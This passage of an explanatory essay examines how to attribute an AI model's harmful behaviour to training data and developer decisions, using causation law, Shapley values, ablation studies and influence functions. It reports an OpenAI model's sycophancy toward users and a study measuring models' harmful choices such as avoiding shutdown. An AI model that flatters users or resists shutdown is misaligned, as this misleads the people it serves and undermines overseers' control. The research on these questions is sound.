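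OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy and had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited it. This is plausible, since adding a reward reduces the relative weight of the others. But the individual results are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so a change that increased it on its own could still have looked beneficial.

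Other accounts put more of the blame on the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same rollback, names only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that teams examining the update concluded it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes a version retrained without the ratings reward. Even the three changes that OpenAI names can be combined in eight ways. The old version has none of the changes and the new one has all of them, so comparing the two can't show how much each change contributed.

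Restoring the old version also removed more than the April update's sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve problem-solving in science and mathematics and the choice of which memories to save, and the rollback gave up those improvements too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the April update, which employees called HH, was replaced by the March version, called GG, which was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

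The rollback made sense as an emergency measure because GG already existed and its behaviour was at least familiar. But GG would be a misleading reference model. Comparing HH with GG would hide any sycophancy they shared, and so understate HH's total sycophancy. It would also attribute to the ratings reward any effects of the memory changes and fresher data. To judge the reward, investigators would need a model trained in the same way as HH but without that reward.

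### Should the developer's own decisions change?

HH was one of many candidate versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained with slightly different recipes. They narrowed the candidates down to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. If no candidate had used the ratings reward, OpenAI might have chosen a different recipe. "The update without the reward" could therefore mean HH's recipe without the reward, or whichever candidate OpenAI would have released in that case.

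Investigators should keep HH's recipe when the claim is about what the reward did to this model. If the claim is that users would have been spared a sycophantic chatbot, the choice of candidate has to vary, because the claim depends on what OpenAI would have released. Investigators should then treat the company's selection rule like a tuning procedure, applying the same rule to the altered candidates and accepting whatever it picks. Where the company relied on judgement, they should keep the decision it made unless records show that the factor influenced it. Otherwise a company could always make the uncheckable claim that it would have noticed the problem, or made the same mistake by another route.

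Keeping every decision fixed would be just as bad. After employees noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit. A reference model trained without the goblin reward but still given this instruction might mention goblins less than any ordinary model, because it never had the habit. Decisions that the company made in response to the removed factor should therefore be removed too.

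Sometimes the factor in question is the decision to release a model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that HH felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Correcting that decision doesn't change any model's training and leaves the earlier version, GG, in place, so GG is the right comparison for this complaint. But GG was sycophantic too, so it would have flattered some of the same users.

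## When several causes would each have been enough

If investigators remove either the forum scrape F or the vendor dataset V from the invented chatbot's training, the rate of harmful advice stays at 12%, because the other dataset is still there. If they remove both, it falls to 2%. The approval reward R is a but-for cause, but neither dataset is, so the but-for test doesn't identify where the chatbot learned its dangerous doses.

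This is a case of overdetermination, since either dataset would have been enough. Causes that work only in combination are easier to handle. OpenAI suspected that the changes in the GPT-4o update might have produced sycophancy only in combination. If so, each change was a but-for cause, because removing any one would have prevented the sycophancy.

We assume from here on that the vendor wrote its text independently, because if it had paraphrased the forum, F would be a but-for cause.

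### Two fires and two rocks

Lawyers' standard example is a pair of fires that start separately, merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, and if both arguments succeed, neither person counts as a cause. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US injury law, makes an exception for such cases and counts each act as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Under that rule, F and V are both causes, provided that "alone" means without the other dataset but with the reward still in place.

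The words "at the same time" matter because of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome and stops another that would have produced it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the difference with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, they overdetermine the breakage. If Suzy's rock gets there first, it pre-empts Billy's, which hits nothing but would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown.

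Pre-emption could easily happen in training. Suppose the company limits how much text on any one medicine goes into the data and fills the quota from the forum first. The forum's dosing posts use up the quota, so the vendor's posts never reach the model. Without the forum, the vendor's posts would have filled the quota and the rate would still have been 12%.

Investigators can't distinguish this case from the original by retraining, because all eight combinations of F, V and R give the same rates with or without the quota. To show that the vendor's posts had no effect, they need a record of the text the model actually trained on.

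### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test to deal with both problems. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the wording that Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, a cause is a condition that was "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". To apply it to F:

1. Find a set of conditions that were actually present and were enough for the outcome. F and R will do, since together they give a rate of 12% with or without V.
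2. Take F out of the set and check whether the rest is still enough. R by itself is not, because the rate is 2% when both datasets are missing.

F is therefore a cause. V is a cause by the same reasoning, using the set of V and R, and R is a cause because neither set is enough without it. A dataset of recipes could be added to either set, but it is not a cause because the set would still be enough without it.

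The test also gives a sensible answer in the quota case, where F and R qualify as causes and V does not. The vendor's dosing posts were never in the training data, so they can't belong to a set of conditions that were actually present.

### Halpern's definition

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern defines causes with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. Write 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let H be 1 if the chatbot has the high rate of harmful advice. Then

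H = min(R, max(F, V))

This means that H is 1 if R is present along with at least one dataset. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for tracing accidents among robots and AI agents, use Halpern's modified definition. A set of factors X is an actual cause of an outcome if

- X and the outcome both actually occurred,
- there are other variables W such that changing X, while holding W at their actual values, prevents the outcome, and
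- no smaller part of X would do.

R is a cause by itself, because it meets these conditions with nothing held fixed. F does not meet them, because setting F to 0 leaves H at 1, even with V held at its actual value of 1. But F and V are parts of a joint cause, because setting both to 0 makes H 0 and setting only one to 0 does not.

In the quota case, investigators can also hold fixed the fact that the vendor's dosing posts did not reach the model. Removing F then takes the rate to 2%, so F is a cause by itself and V is not part of any cause. The resulting model has neither the forum nor the vendor's dosing posts, although the company's procedure would have let the vendor's posts in. That makes it the wrong reference model for predicting what would have happened without the forum, but a good one for finding out what produced the behaviour.

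Du and Chen report a proof that their version of this method picks out the same factors as NESS in "monotone" models, where adding a factor can never prevent the outcome. The invented chatbot is monotone, but real training often isn't, because some data make harm less likely, as the medical encyclopedia did when it partly offset the vendor's bad posts.

### What does "sufficient" mean?

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) argues that most other definitions of causation depend on vague English, such as "sufficient condition". A dataset is never sufficient without computers, electricity and a training program, so somebody has to decide what to take for granted. Halpern writes down the equations first and defines causes relative to them. Two people who use different equations can still disagree, but Halpern regards this as an advantage because they will then be arguing about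 which equations describe the world better.

Beckers replies that NESS can use the same equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if the equation gives that outcome whatever values the other variables take. F = 1 and R = 1 are together sufficient, because H is then 1 for either value of V. R = 1 alone is not, because H would be 0 if F and V were both 0. Beckers also points out that Wright had already separated causal sufficiency, which runs from cause to effect, from purely logical sufficiency.

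This answers the part of the objection that is specific to NESS, but a difficulty remains for both approaches. An investigator could replace F and V with one variable, "dangerous dosing posts from any source", which would be an ordinary but-for cause, and both descriptions of the chatbot would be accurate. The equations also leave out the randomness of training, which gave five models trained with R rates between 9% and 15%. "Sufficient" therefore has to mean something like "enough to keep the average rate above a stated level", and investigators should choose that level in advance.

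### How much did each factor contribute?

NESS gives only a yes or a no. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Halpern's example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner has a degree of 1, because changing any of them would change the result. After an 11–0 win, five other votes would have to change first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. For the chatbot, N is 0 for R. It is 1 for F, because F makes a difference once V is gone. R's degree is therefore 1, and F and V have 1/2 each.

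These three numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole, as Du and Chen also stress. To divide the 10 excess points among the factors, investigators can use Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. They imagine adding the factors one at a time, credit each factor with the increase it brings, and average these credits over every possible order.

| Order in which the factors are added | Rate after each addition | Factor credited with the 10 points |
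|---|---|---|
| F, V, R | 2%, 2%, 12% | R |
| V, F, R | 2%, 2%, 12% | R |
| F, R, V | 2%, 12%, 12% | R |
| V, R, F | 2%, 12%, 12% | R |
| R, F, V | 2%, 12%, 12% | F |
| R, V, F | 2%, 12%, 12% | V |

R gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 6.67 points. F and V get 1.67 each. The various measures answer different questions:

| Measure | R | F | V | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
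| But-for effect | 10 points | 0 | 0 | How far would the rate fall if only this factor were missing? |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause | Did it help to make up a set of conditions that was enough? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close was the outcome to depending on it? |
| Shapley share | 6.67 points | 1.67 points | 1.67 points | How could the 10 points be divided so that nothing is left over? |

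A developer who wants to fix the chatbot should use the but-for effects of removing each cause and of removing groups of causes. Removing F alone would not lower the rate, even though F's Shapley share is 1.67 points. Removing R would lower it by the full 10 points. Shapley shares are useful mainly when people have already agreed to split a bill.

Shapley shares also depend on how investigators divide up the data. If they treat F and V as one dataset, that dataset and R get 5 points each. If they treat them as two, the data's total falls to 3.33. They could also count every dosing post separately, using the earlier figures of 1,000 posts, any 50 of which are enough for the full rate. In almost every order, at least 50 posts come before R. R then gets about 9.75 points and the posts together get about 0.25. The chatbot is the same in each calculation, so a data supplier could shrink its apparent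 share by persuading investigators to count smaller units.

Neither measure depends on what anyone knew. Halpern defines a separate degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and no one knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a company that buys from ten vendors, knowing that exactly one sells dangerous medical text, can't excuse itself by saying each purchase was probably harmless.

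### A defence of the but-for test

Robertson defends the but-for test as the right tool for ordinary negligence cases if courts apply it carefully. The four steps described earlier remove some apparent overdetermination. If the complaint is that the company screened neither dataset, the correction applies to both, so the company can't use one unscreened dataset to excuse the other.

Identifying the injury precisely can help too. Suppose only the forum had posts about paracetamol, and a user took a dangerous dose of it on the chatbot's advice. The forum may well be a but-for cause of that advice, even though removing the forum would leave the overall rate unchanged.

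Overdetermination remains when different people are responsible for the two datasets and either dataset alone would have led to the same injury. If the injured user sues the vendor and the forum's operator, each can argue that the other's dataset would have caused the injury anyway. Applying the but-for test more carefully does not solve this, so the test needs an exception like the one for two fires. Dropping the test everywhere would be a mistake, however, because NESS is harder to explain to a jury and seldom leads to a different answer in cases without redundancy.

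### Covid-19 and the bus

The UK Supreme Court's *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) is the most thorough recent treatment of redundant causes by a court. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, brought this test case to settle whether insurers had to pay businesses that lost income in the pandemic. Many policies covered losses resulting from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises.

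The insurers relied on the but-for test. In March 2020 the government restricted businesses across the country in response to all the known cases of Covid-19. If one 25-mile circle had been free of the disease, the government would probably have done the same, so the cases inside that circle made no difference. But about 20 such circles cover England, and the same argument applies to each of them, which would mean that no cases caused the restrictions.

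The court agreed that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases, and that when it goes wrong it usually counts too many things as causes. For example, it counts the decision to build a ship as a cause of the ship's wreck. But the test can also exclude real causes, and not only in cases like the two fires. The court discussed an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's pushing destroyed the bus.

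The Restatement's exception, read literally, doesn't cover the bus, because nobody could have pushed it over alone. The NESS test does cover it, because if 14 people are needed, any 14 of those pushing form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set. Six others would have to stop pushing before one person's effort made a difference, so each person's degree of responsibility is 1/7.

The court held that every case of Covid-19 that had occurred by the date of a government measure was a separate and equally effective cause of that measure. A business therefore had to show only that at least one of those cases was within its circle.

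One insurer, QBE, had proposed a compromise in which courts would compare the number of cases inside the circle with the number outside. The court called this unworkable, because nothing in the policies indicated whether the inside cases had to be 50%, 40% or 30% of the total. It would also have had strange results, because a few extra cases outside the circle could have cancelled a business's cover even if the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them.

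### What belongs in the comparison

A second part of the judgment concerns policies that covered losses when official restrictions stopped a business from using its premises. Suppose a restaurant normally takes £10,000 a week and has to close. If it alone had stayed open, it would have taken £1,000, because most customers had to stay at home. Has it lost £10,000 or £1,000?

The insurer Hiscox argued for the smaller kind of figure. Using the example of a nail salon, its lawyer proposed comparing the salon's income with what it would have earned if nail salons could open but every other restriction remained. The judges replied that, applied consistently, this reasoning leads to a world in which only the insured salon is open. That might not help Hiscox, because without competitors the salon's turnover might well have been higher than it actually was. The judges thought no reasonable customer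 would have understood the policy to cover "such a narrow and fanciful risk".

They also rejected the lower court's solution, which was to remove the whole pandemic from the counterfactual and treat every resulting loss as insured. Under their own rule, the loss must result from the insured chain of events, from disease to restriction to closure. If it does, the insurer can't reduce the payment on the grounds that other effects of the same pandemic would have caused the loss anyway, so the restaurant's loss is £10,000.

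Unrelated events still affect how much the insurer owes. The judges considered a restaurant whose star chef was already due to leave on April 1. If the departure would have cut takings to £7,000 a week, the insurer owes £7,000 for each week after that date. The insurer owes nothing if closing the premises made no real contribution to the loss. For example, a travel agency that lost its walk-in customers only because nobody could travel would not be covered.

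The UK Supreme Court's press summary adds that the same principle governs policy terms that adjust payments for business trends. It also says the court overruled *Orient-Express*, an earlier decision about a hotel in hurricane-damaged New Orleans. The two judges who wrote the main judgment in 2021 had both supported the result they overruled, one as an arbitrator in that case and the other as the judge on appeal.

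### Millions of similar documents

The rule about individual cases of disease fits the dosing posts well at first sight. Because 50 of the 1,000 posts are enough, no single post is necessary or sufficient. Each is still a cause under NESS, like the people pushing the bus. Its degree of responsibility for the full 12% rate is 1/951, because 950 other posts would have to be removed before removing it changed the rate.

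A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users might come from millions of ordinary conversations. Wright argues that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood is a cause of the damage, because otherwise a flood made of a million people's teaspoons would have no cause. Wright would not blame someone for so trivial a contribution, but treats this as a judgement about responsibility, not causation. The UK Supreme Court disagreed that causation is purely a matter of fact, and held that whether one event among very many counts as a cause depends on why somebody is asking.

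Training also differs from the government's decision. The court relied on a finding that ministers had responded to all the cases taken together, but a model is trained on documents in sequence, and each one changes the weights according to how badly the model predicts it. By the millionth agreeable conversation, the model may predict such text so well that the conversation changes it very little. The early documents could have produced most of the effect before training reached the later ones, which is closer to pre-emption than to the bus case. Treating all the documents as equally effective causes would then be wrong. Investigators could check this if the company had recorded the model's error on such documents throughout training.

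The rule about shared origins greatly changes the result in the invented case. A reference model that lacks F but keeps V has a rate of 12%, so F appears to have no effect. But suppose both datasets got in because the company had decided not to screen medical text. Then, as in the pandemic example, V is another result of the same underlying cause and should not be used to discount F's effect. The comparison is now with a model that lacks the dosing posts from both datasets, and the difference is 10 points. This is a good rule when records identify one decision behind both datasets.

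Removing a common origin and everything that arises from it is much less useful for millions of agreeable conversations. The pandemic was a distinct event, and the judges could separate it from a chef's plans to leave. The conversations have no such common origin, except perhaps something like "people prefer to be agreed with". Removing everything that arises from that preference would remove a great deal of ordinary language, and the resulting reference model might hardly be able to hold a conversation.

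The analogy with insurance is also legally weak. The judges said their conclusion was about the effect of these insurance contracts, and that judgements of fault or responsibility were not relevant to it. An insurer has accepted a premium for taking on a defined risk, often with a limit on the payment (£100,000 for any one loss in one of the policies), whereas someone who posted on a forum has not agreed to take on any risk. If everyone who contributed a document were liable for all the harm a model did, their liability would bear no relation to what they had done.

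Courts have been less generous in injury cases. *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, a note by the law firm CMS on claims over Covid-19 in care homes, reports that the court threw out the Covid part of the claims. The claimants wanted to use an existing exception to the but-for test. CMS warns that the exception could have made somebody liable for every later infection in a home because of a minor lapse. Claimants can still try to prove ordinary but-for causation. Clyde & Co's *Proving causation, especially in “multi-agent” and “low exposure” disease cases* (2024) also describes two failed attempts in 2024 to relax the rules in British injury cases.

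The analogy works best where there is a contract. If V's vendor had promised to cover losses "arising from" its data, the judgment would be a strong argument against letting the vendor avoid liability by pointing to the forum.

### Images that depend on no single source

Experiments with image generators suggest that dependence on individual sources fades as datasets grow. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) studied how each image from a diffusion model would have changed if a given source had been missing from the training data. Diffusion models produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training a new model for every source would have taken too much computation, so they trained ensembles, which are groups of models that average their predictions.

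Most of their ensembles had 22 members, each trained on about half of the data. To remove a source, they switched off every member that had trained on it and generated the image again from the same random noise. The remaining members had never trained on that source, so the removal was exact and required no retraining. Each source had a different combination of members, and all combinations were the same size, so every other source still had at least one member left. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, so a small ensemble can handle a very large number of sources.

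They checked the method against retraining in two ways. First, they removed whole classes of image, such as all pictures of one digit, and the removed classes became rarer by similar amounts under both methods. Second, they took 384 small images and trained 385 models, one on the full set and one without each image, using the same starting weights and batches and replacing the missing image with a black one. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight most similar-looking ones. This happened 272 times with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods gave similar counts, but the test doesn't show that they pick out the same influential images.

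Dai and Gifford then trained 23 ensembles on digits, clothes, faces, artworks and other pictures, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. For each generated image, they measured the counterfactual radius, which is the largest change that removing any one source could produce. The radius shrank steadily as training sets grew. They extrapolate that with 100 million training images, removing any one source would make a barely perceptible difference. That is far more images than they tested, although the trend was consistent across very different kinds of picture.

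They also found that resemblance can be a misleading sign of influence. In an ensemble trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, some generated digits closely resembled a training digit, yet removing that digit from the training data made no visible difference to the output. Presumably the many similar digits that remained were enough to produce it.

Dai and Gifford also tested a separate ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white. In 14 of its 3,731 generated images (0.4%), no pixel changed whichever source they removed. They call such images "unattributable". Exact matches were easier to get in this ensemble because pixels that can only be black or white hide small changes, and because each source was used in only about a tenth of the members, so removing it left most of the ensemble intact. Exact matches are unlikely in ordinary images with continuous shades, where the more relevant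 finding is that the changes become too small to see.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that these experiments removed only one source at a time, so an unattributable image is one for which no individual source was a but-for cause. The image still depends on the training data as a whole, since an untrained network would produce only noise. The results also don't show whether several sources were each enough for the image or whether each contributed a little that rounding concealed. Dai and Gifford suggest that such images might get around copyright rules that require access to a work, because the generator needed no particular work to produce them. The same reasoning would excuse all 20 people who pushed the bus, because no particular person's push was needed.

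Redundancy inside networks causes similar trouble for researchers who switch off one component at a time to see what it does. Mueller notes that this method can miss components that do the same job, and that researchers have found backup components that take over when another fails. As of 2024, however, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller thinks components more often add to one another's effects, so that each makes some measurable difference. If training data usually work this way, removing one source will often reveal part of its effect, though that part may be too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

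Mueller recommends adding components as well as removing them, and this works for datasets too. Adding F to a model trained with R alone raises the rate from 2% to 12%, while removing F from the full model changes nothing. A large gap between the two effects is a sign of redundancy. For 20 datasets, the two tests take 42 training runs per seed, including the full model and the model with none of them, compared with more than a million to try every combination. But they would miss a case like the bus, where adding one person to nobody or taking one away from 20 makes no difference. To detect such cases, investigators have to add and remove groups.

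### Letting everyone off, or blaming everyone

If investigators test each data source separately and count it as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, a model can do serious harm with nobody held responsible for its data. A developer would even be safer with two bad datasets than with one, because removing either would leave the other to cause the harm. Larger training sets make this defence available more often. The best protection is to group the data before testing, by supplier or by the decision that let them in, and to test the removal of each whole group as well as its parts.

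NESS creates the opposite danger of identifying too many causes. Under NESS, everyone who wrote one of the 1,000 dosing posts is a cause of the chatbot's advice, including someone who posted once, years earlier, and had never heard of the company. For a habit as common as agreeing with people, the causes could include almost everyone who has written online. A court could not use such a broad finding to choose among them, and a developer could use it to argue that society is at fault.

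Wright reports general agreement that a person should not be liable, even if they helped cause an injury, when their contribution was trivial beside the others and was neither necessary nor sufficient for the injury. That rule would excuse someone who wrote a single post, but not the supplier of either dataset, because each dataset had enough dosing posts to produce the full 12% rate once the reward was in place. The rule would be harder to apply to a supplier with 40 of the 1,000 posts. Those 40 are too few to produce the full rate, but with the reward and none of the other posts, they would still have produced a rate of 10%.

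## Estimating a reference model that nobody can afford to train

If each run cost as much as training the larger Olmo 3 model, the 42 runs needed to test 20 datasets would cost about $115 million, so investigators usually have to use a less complete method. The most direct option is to retrain a full-size model once or twice with one kind of data left out. Retraining a much smaller model costs less, but investigators then have to extrapolate the results to the full size. Estimates calculated from the finished model cost even less, but they describe a different counterfactual. A developer who plans ahead can also build a model from separable parts, which makes removal inexpensive and exact, but only for those parts.

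### Pretraining without one kind of text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strong filter rejected every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. On questions with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%, the results were:

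| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, with all four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

In the second row, the text that the filter removed accounts for all of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance. In the first row, it accounts for only about 8 of the 18 points above chance. The other 10 could come from documents that the filter missed, or from tricks that work on multiple-choice tests.

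O'Brien and colleagues also tried a more selective filter, in which a second program reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The two biology scores fell almost as far, to 35.3% and 25.7%, so the strong filter's removal of harmless biology probably contributed little to the drop in scores. In a further test, the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The models could still use the knowledge that filtering had removed once it was supplied, so the same filter might make little difference to a chatbot that can search the web.

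In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether stories and articles about AI misbehaving make models misbehave. Their unfiltered model began from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered checkpoint. For the filtered model, they removed most text about AI, 9.30% of the pretraining data, and replaced it by repeating other documents. Two more models trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They tested each model in thousands of situations with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting action, such as avoiding shutdown.

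| Model before fine-tuning | Harmful choices, questions related to the invented documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The 14-point difference between the first two models is the effect of nearly all writing about AI, including neutral and favourable writing, so we can't attribute all of it to stories about dangerous machines. Adding more of these stories raised the rate by only 6 points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. We would expect this if the ordinary web already contains enough of them to produce most of the effect.

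Fine-tuning then reversed one of these comparisons. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, after which the model trained with extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one. They suggest that a tendency that is strong early in training may be easier to correct later. The extra documents would therefore appear harmful in a comparison of base models but not in a comparison of finished models. The finished models are the right ones to compare when the complaint is about a released chatbot.

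Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, or roughly $40,000 at the rental price used in the Olmo 3 estimate. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so their error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across seeds. Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The difference between two models would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of 6 points but would be unlikely to produce one of 14. Training the first two models twice more each would cost about $160,000, which is not much to spend on evidence in a large lawsuit.

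O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge and tendencies respond differently to filtering. A precise fact comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never trains on them doesn't learn it. Toxic or compliant behaviour needs no precise knowledge, and two earlier groups found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke after safety training. A model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, a reference model trained without a harmful source could behave worse than the actual model. The results on AI stories only partly fit this explanation, because filtering reduced harmful choices before fine-tuning, though adding good examples reduced them much more.

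### What a filter leaves behind

Removing whole documents can leave much of the unwanted material in place, because a page about football may include two sentences on a knee operation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared dropping medical documents from the pretraining data with hiding individual medical tokens wherever they occurred. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

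They measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, filtering documents was like cutting the computation by a factor of about 30, and hiding tokens was like cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both methods produce "the model without medical text", so an investigator who only filtered documents could greatly underestimate what medical text contributes. The effect was also greater in larger models.

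Later training can undo much of the difference. *DETER* (2026), which describes a way of training against unwanted knowledge during pretraining, reports that the largest filtered model tested needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still did worse on hazardous biology after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related papers. The two measures differ, and a model can probably learn to predict a field's style and vocabulary long before it can answer questions about it. Still, if a company removes a subject from pretraining but fine-tunes on even a small dataset about it, the reference model may look much like the actual one.

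### Using a small model in place of a large one

Many companies choose data by training small models, called proxies, and assuming that the data will affect a large model in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption by training models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and comparing their prediction errors on six kinds of text. Across datasets, the errors of proxies with 57 million weights mostly rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the proxies took 175 times less computation to train.

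The smallest proxies, with 40 million weights, tracked the large models poorly on two tests of reading and factual knowledge. Other proxies remained informative even on tests where they did no better than guessing, because the probabilities they gave to the right answers still changed with the choice of data. An investigator whose proxy is too small to hold a sensible conversation could likewise measure how likely it is to produce a dangerous dose, instead of counting how often it does.

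A proxy's settings can matter as much as its size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on two versions of a web dataset, one of them with more duplicates removed. At one ordinary learning rate the first version produced the better model, and at a slightly higher rate the second did. They explain this by looking at a single update with learning rate η:

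change in error ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how well the direction of the update suits the test, and c measures how much the error curves upward in that direction. Suppose one dataset has a = 3 and c = 40, and another has a = 2 and c = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first reduces the error by 0.028 and the second by 0.0195. At 0.1, the first reduces it by 0.10 and the second by 0.15, so their order reverses.

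Their remedy is to train the proxies at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small proxies and individually tuned models with a billion weights to more than 0.95, where 1 would mean they ranked the datasets in the same order. This is a good way to choose data, but it doesn't produce a reference model, because a model trained at such a low rate learns too little to show most behaviours.

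Some effects may change direction with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines training with abundant computation and limited text. It gives formulas for the amount of computation at which low-quality text stops hurting performance and starts helping, so that it is best not to filter at all. *DataDecide* (2025) adds that predictability depends on the behaviour. In a collection of models trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, small models predicted the best dataset for some knowledge tests with little computation, but results on a test of social understanding were hard to predict at every size.

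A single proxy is therefore weak evidence about a model many times larger. Training proxies at three or four sizes is more useful, because it shows whether the effect is stable, growing or shrinking as models get larger. If removing the forum scrape from the invented chatbot's data made no difference at any size, investigators could reasonably doubt that it made a large difference at full scale. If the effect doubled with each step up in size, they would know the direction of the trend but would still be guessing at how large the effect is at full scale.

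### The influence function

Like MAGIC, the usual influence function extends the effect of a tiny change in an straight line to full removal, but it works from the finished model and ignores how training got there. For a removed example e and a test question t, the estimate is

change in error on t ≈ (1/N) ∇L(t)ᵀ Q⁻¹ ∇L(e)

N is the number of training examples and L is the model's error on an example. ∇L(e) is the direction in which the weights move when e is removed from training. Q, usually called the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training error curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, Q⁻¹, makes the movement small in directions where it would sharply increase the error on the other examples. ∇L(t) converts the movement into a change in error on the test question, t.

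For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which learns the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. If the error is half the squared distance, the curvature is 1 and the slope for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it would move the weight to 5 − 9/10 = 4.1. The true average of the other nine is 4.0, and the prediction is slightly off because the formula extrapolates in a straight line.

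Neural networks are much harder. For a model with 7 billion weights, Q would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate its inverse. The formula also assumes that training has one best solution and that the model has reached it, which is rarely true of a network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

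1. The warm-start gap. The formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the original random weights. A network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
2. The proximity gap. To make Q invertible, researchers add a constant called damping. This has the same effect as penalizing any movement away from the existing weights.
3. The non-convergence gap. Developers usually stop training before the error has reached its minimum. Further training would change the model even with the same data, and a comparison can mistake that change for an effect of the missing example.
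4. The linearization error. The true response is a curve, and the formula follows a straight line.
5. The solver error. The calculation of Q⁻¹ is only approximate.

Bae and colleagues found that the first three accounted for most of the difference in every kind of neural network they tested, including a small language model. They call these three "gaps" because they come from estimating a different quantity, and reserve "error" for the last two, which come from estimating that quantity badly.

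### The counterfactual that influence functions describe

Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that the formula does estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(e) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

θˢ stands for the finished model's weights and f for a model's outputs. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new outputs on the training examples have moved from the old ones. The middle term rewards a larger error on the removed example, with ε usually set to 1/N. The last term, in which λ is the damping, penalizes movement of the weights.

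The proximal Bregman response function describes the finished model after someone has made it worse at one example while changing its other answers and its weights as little as possible. A but-for reference model, which is trained without that example, might be very different if, for instance, the example was an early document that changed how the model learned medicine in general. The proximal Bregman response function keeps nearly everything the finished model learned afterwards, including whatever it learned because of that document.

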